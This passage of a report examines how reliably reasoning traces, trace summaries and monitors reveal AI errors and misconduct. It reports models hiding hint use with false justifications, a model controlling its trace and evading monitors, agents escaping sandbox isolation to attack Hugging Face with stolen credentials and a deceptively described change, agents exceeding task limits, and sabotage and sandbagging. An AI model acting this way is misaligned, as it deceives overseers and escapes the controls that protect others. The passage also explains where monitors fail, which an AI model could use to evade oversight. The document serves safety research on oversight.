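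The model writing the summary may also repair an error without saying so. Suppose the model solving the fraction problem never corrects its misreading. It gets 14/11, recalls from its training that the answer is 14, and confirms that 14/35 equals 2/5. A summary might then read, "Setting x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5 gives x = 14." This derivation is valid but doesn't appear in the trace. The reader would conclude that the model had solved the problem when it had only checked an answer it remembered.

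Summaries are especially likely to omit abandoned attempts, because these seem irrelevant once the model has switched to another approach. But an abandoned attempt can show how close the model came to a wrong answer. In the original fraction trace, the model reread the question only because 14/11 looked odd. If the misreading had produced a whole number, the model might have accepted it. Abandoned attempts can also affect later reasoning. Feng and colleagues showed this by removing them, which raised accuracy.

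Sometimes the model drops an attempt without a good reason. One participant in the ReasonDiag study examined a trace about which New York Yankee had the most walks in the 1977 baseball season. The model gathered facts about one candidate, Roy White, then moved on without comparing him with the others. A summary that named only the player the model chose would not show that the model never ruled White out.

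In the same trace, the model first gave some of its statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then later repeated them as established facts, although it had found no new evidence. A summary based on the later statements would leave out those phrases and make the statistics sound more certain than the evidence justified.

The summary may even make the reasoning seem better checked than it was. One of ReTrace's examples is a school problem about a girl saving for a $100 wallet. R1 calculates that she will have $95 and needs $5 more, then repeats the same sums several times. According to Gemini's summary, R1 "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". One of these, an "alternative algebraic approach", was to write 50 + 15 + 30 + M = 100 and solve for M. Gemini also labelled some of the rechecks "Correction", although they corrected nothing. The answer is right, so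 this did no harm here, but a reader could mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

If a summary lacks a premise, the reader can't tell whether the full trace lacks it too. A strict checker would raise a false alarm whenever the premise was in the trace, while a lenient one would assume it was there and miss real gaps.

### When a summary would still help

A summary could improve checking overall despite these losses. If a summary keeps a share k of a trace's errors and a checker catches a share c of those, the checker catches k × c of the original errors. GPT-4-turbo found 57% of the wrong sections in DeltaBench's long traces. If it could find 80% of the errors in a short summary, the summary would need to keep at least 71% of the trace's errors (0.57/0.80) for GPT-4-turbo to do as well as before.

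Checkers could also raise far fewer false alarms on a sound summary than on a sound trace, because the summary has fewer steps to misjudge. This assumes that summarizing introduces no gaps or mistakes.

A second person reading a raw trace may notice errors the first missed, but no number of readers can find errors that a summary left out, unless they work through the problem themselves. If a summary keeps 71% of the errors, its readers can find at most 71% from the summary alone. Several summaries by different models would raise that limit only to the extent that they left out different errors.

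Good results with raw traces therefore don't establish that summaries are safe to rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar point about the traces themselves, arguing that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence. A developer may disclose a trace that doesn't reflect the model's internal computation, and a monitor may predict behaviour correctly from a trace whose faithfulness nobody has verified. A summary adds another stage between the model and the monitor, and k measures how much gets through it.

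None of the studies above measured k, but estimating it would take fairly little work. Researchers could summarize the annotated DeltaBench traces and count how many of the marked errors remain visible, disappear or are corrected in the summaries. They could then give some readers the summaries and others the raw traces, and compare the errors each group finds and the false alarms it raises. Only the developers of commercial models, or outsiders they give access to, could run the same test on those models' hidden traces.

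## Reading long traces for signs of misconduct

Developers read the raw traces that they hide from users, partly to find out whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. A monitor, meaning a person or model that looks for misconduct, may need only one revealing passage to raise an alarm, whereas a step checker has to confirm that every relevant step is valid before certifying a trace.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. One of them wrote, "There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes this line and examines how the agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who read the line would know that the isolation had failed, without checking any of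 the agent's technical work.

A trace with steps that fail a check can still reveal what a model is doing. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a monitor may find a wrong derivation even in a trace that the model needs to reach its answer.

### How length affects detection and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads a trace passage by passage and raises an alarm if it flags any passage. In a trace with misconduct, each passage has a 2% chance of revealing the misconduct and being flagged. In a trace without misconduct, each passage has a 0.1% chance of being flagged. If passages are independent, the monitor catches misconduct in a trace of n passages with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and raises a false alarm on a trace without misconduct with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

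| Passages | Misconduct caught | Innocent traces flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Misconduct caught × innocent traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.60 |
| 200 | 98% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 33% | 0.3% | 0.67 |

The fourth column assumes that one trace in 1,000 contains misconduct. As in step checking, false alarms build up as traces get longer, but longer traces also give the monitor more chances to catch misconduct. Most of that benefit comes at shorter lengths. Detection is already almost at its maximum at 200 passages, and going from 200 to 400 nearly doubles the share of innocent traces flagged.

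Longer traces help the monitor only if the extra passages contain evidence of misconduct. Padding would add only false alarms. If the model never mentions the misconduct in 40% of the bad traces, the monitor can't catch more than 60% of them from the text, however long they are.

### How often a trace mentions what influenced the answer

Studies of faithfulness give some idea of how much traces leave out. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them in their traces. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications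 instead and, according to *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models are now old. *Lie to Me* repeats the test on 12 newer or comparable models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and across models it was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

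These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A monitor may also detect a hint's influence when the trace doesn't acknowledge it, at least when the kind of influence is known in advance. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones in a small, balanced set of factual questions with hints that appealed to authority.

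The Anthropic researchers found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so a long trace isn't necessarily faithful. Harder questions could have caused both the length and the omissions.

### Scoring a monitor

Reading traces for misconduct became a common safety proposal in 2025. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of the findings behind it. Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that monitors were better at detecting reward hacking, in which a coding agent earns the reward without doing the intended task, when they could read the agent's traces than when they saw only its actions and outputs. In July, Emmons and colleagues found that models had more difficulty evading a monitor when they needed the trace to work out how to do the task.

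The same month, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in trace monitoring alongside other safety methods in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that developers could lose the ability to monitor traces through their own design decisions.

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests that OpenAI now uses on new models. Monitorability in this sense belongs to a pair, the model that writes the trace and the monitor that reads it. The suite has three kinds of test:

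- Intervention tests add something to the task, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solution paths and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

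The score, g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it passes, so that a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In its simplest form, used in the last column of the table above, the score is the product of the two shares.

Intervention tests need to correct for the chance that a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 50. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 24 of the 50, its score in the suite is 24/30, or 80%.

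Fu and colleagues show that this figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that all 24 reports fall on answers the hint caused. If 20 of the reports fell on answers the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 4 of the 30, or 13%. The true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 80%, and testing more runs would not narrow that range. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent bounds in a research note in October 2026.

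The choice of bound can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe in its traces how hints and similar additions affected its answers. On one set of logic problems, its score rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound but fell by 6.22 points under the lower bound. A longer trace might raise the upper bound in the same way, by mentioning a hint more often whether or not the hint changed the answer.

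### Longer traces from the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the suite to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores generally rose with trace length, as Guan and colleagues had also found.

OpenAI varied length within each model by changing its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The test environments stayed the same, so harder problems can't explain the trend, though they might in DeltaBench or the agent studies. However, reasoning effort changes more than length. A model that thinks longer may misbehave more or less often, or more obviously. OpenAI also reported a result for an outcome-property test if it had at least three positive cases, so some points could rest on very few.

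The gain can't come just from flagging more traces, because false alarms lower the score. Long traces did cause some false alarms. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the monitor wrongly flagged traces in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried a hack and then reverted it, or had used tricks that looked suspicious but weren't violations. Math graders have a similar problem with errors that a model later corrects.

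It is unclear whether weaker monitors also benefit, because the monitor in these results was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, at high reasoning effort, and the system card doesn't compare it with a weaker one. Tu and colleagues found that weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace, so a weak monitor might likewise accept a model's excuses.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its traces are less likely to contain incriminating information. It adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection. But the system card also reports that the traces were less monitorable in ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything.

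Most of the gap between Astra and Sol in the ordinary tests came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. At medium effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, most of the gap disappeared in three environments.

It remained in two others, one of which used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the trace would have missed evidence in the answer.

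Shorter traces are a problem for monitors partly because Astra can do more without writing anything down. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a trace may have grown about tenfold. The finding by Emmons and colleagues applies only to tasks that require written reasoning, and fewer and fewer tasks do.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tests this with harmless instructions, such as reasoning only in lowercase. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had called the lack of control reassuring. Longer traces are harder to control, which is another reason they may be better evidence. Astra can sometimes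 evade monitors when instructed to, and does so more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Later reports suggest that Astra isn't an isolated case. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their ability to control the trace. It describes these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own tests.

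### Traces and actions

OpenAI compares monitors given only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or both. Across the ordinary tests, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than those limited to actions.

Reading the trace helps more with some kinds of misconduct than others. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts. Actions are weaker evidence of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a bad result looks much the same whether the model tried and failed or didn't try. But in OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see the actions caught significantly more sabotage than monitors that read only the trace.

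A trace can also discuss a rule that the model then breaks. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks and examined a set of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed the limits of its task. Astra considered those limits in every run, but often went on to attack targets outside them. A monitor would need to see the model's actions to tell the runs in which it broke the limits from those in which it respected them.

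Showing a monitor the full trace can make it miss more violations. Exame reports an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated runs where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of runs or an explanation for the difference.

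The leniency that Tu and colleagues found in model judges is one possible cause. We would need the false-alarm rate to check this, and Exame doesn't report it. If false alarms also fell, the monitor may have become more reluctant to flag anything. If they didn't, the trace made the monitor worse at telling violations from normal behaviour.

AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full traces, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

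### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

METR's investigation involved far more text than people could read. About 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces.

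Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 54,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work, to read them all. At the investigators' final allowance for model use, 400 million tokens a minute, models could have read the same text in a little over three minutes.

OpenAI found the relevant runs with a simple text search for the message board's location, which selected 1,196 of the transcripts. It was much harder to understand what the agents had done than to find the ones that had used the board.

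The investigators gave most of that work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which searched for patterns and picked out a small number of excerpts for people to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could, but the excerpts were hard to interpret without context and the reports were often hard to follow, so the investigators had to defer substantially to the models.

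| Possible weakness | What METR found | What METR could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing messages | The main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through OpenAI's package system, by OpenAI's estimate | That agents had altered or deleted messages |
| Missing activity | The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | That a few relevant agents were absent |
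| Falsified records | Over 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls, all small tests and easy to spot | Tampering that left no sign in the transcript |
| Errors by the models doing the analysis | Several errors that went unnoticed for some time | Further errors, or deliberate deception |

One error was an early chart that left out a large amount of data. In another case, a model invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

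METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The model that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second model review the write-up, it suggested that the first model might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

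Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader may have made this worse, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that reading this much material without AI help would have been infeasible in the time available.

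### Catching misconduct while it happens

METR reconstructed events weeks later, but a live monitor must alert someone in time to intervene. By October 2026, OpenAI was using several layers of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detectors first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and other agents can read the full transcript to decide whether to involve a person.

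OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

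These results are encouraging, but the replay used an incident OpenAI already knew about. Neither case shows how much the trace contributed, because the system also uses internal activity and actions. Business Today doesn't report the number of false alarms.

A simulation in the Astra system card gives a better idea of how many flags people might have to review. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra produce the next turn in each, and used its monitor to grade the results on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting data without approval. It gave flags at level 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400. People could read all 34 serious cases, but any serious misconduct the monitor graded too low would be among the thousands of minor flags or the unflagged tasks.

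Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor had so far assigned this level only by mistake or in artificial tests, so OpenAI had no real cases to measure how many such plans the monitor would catch.
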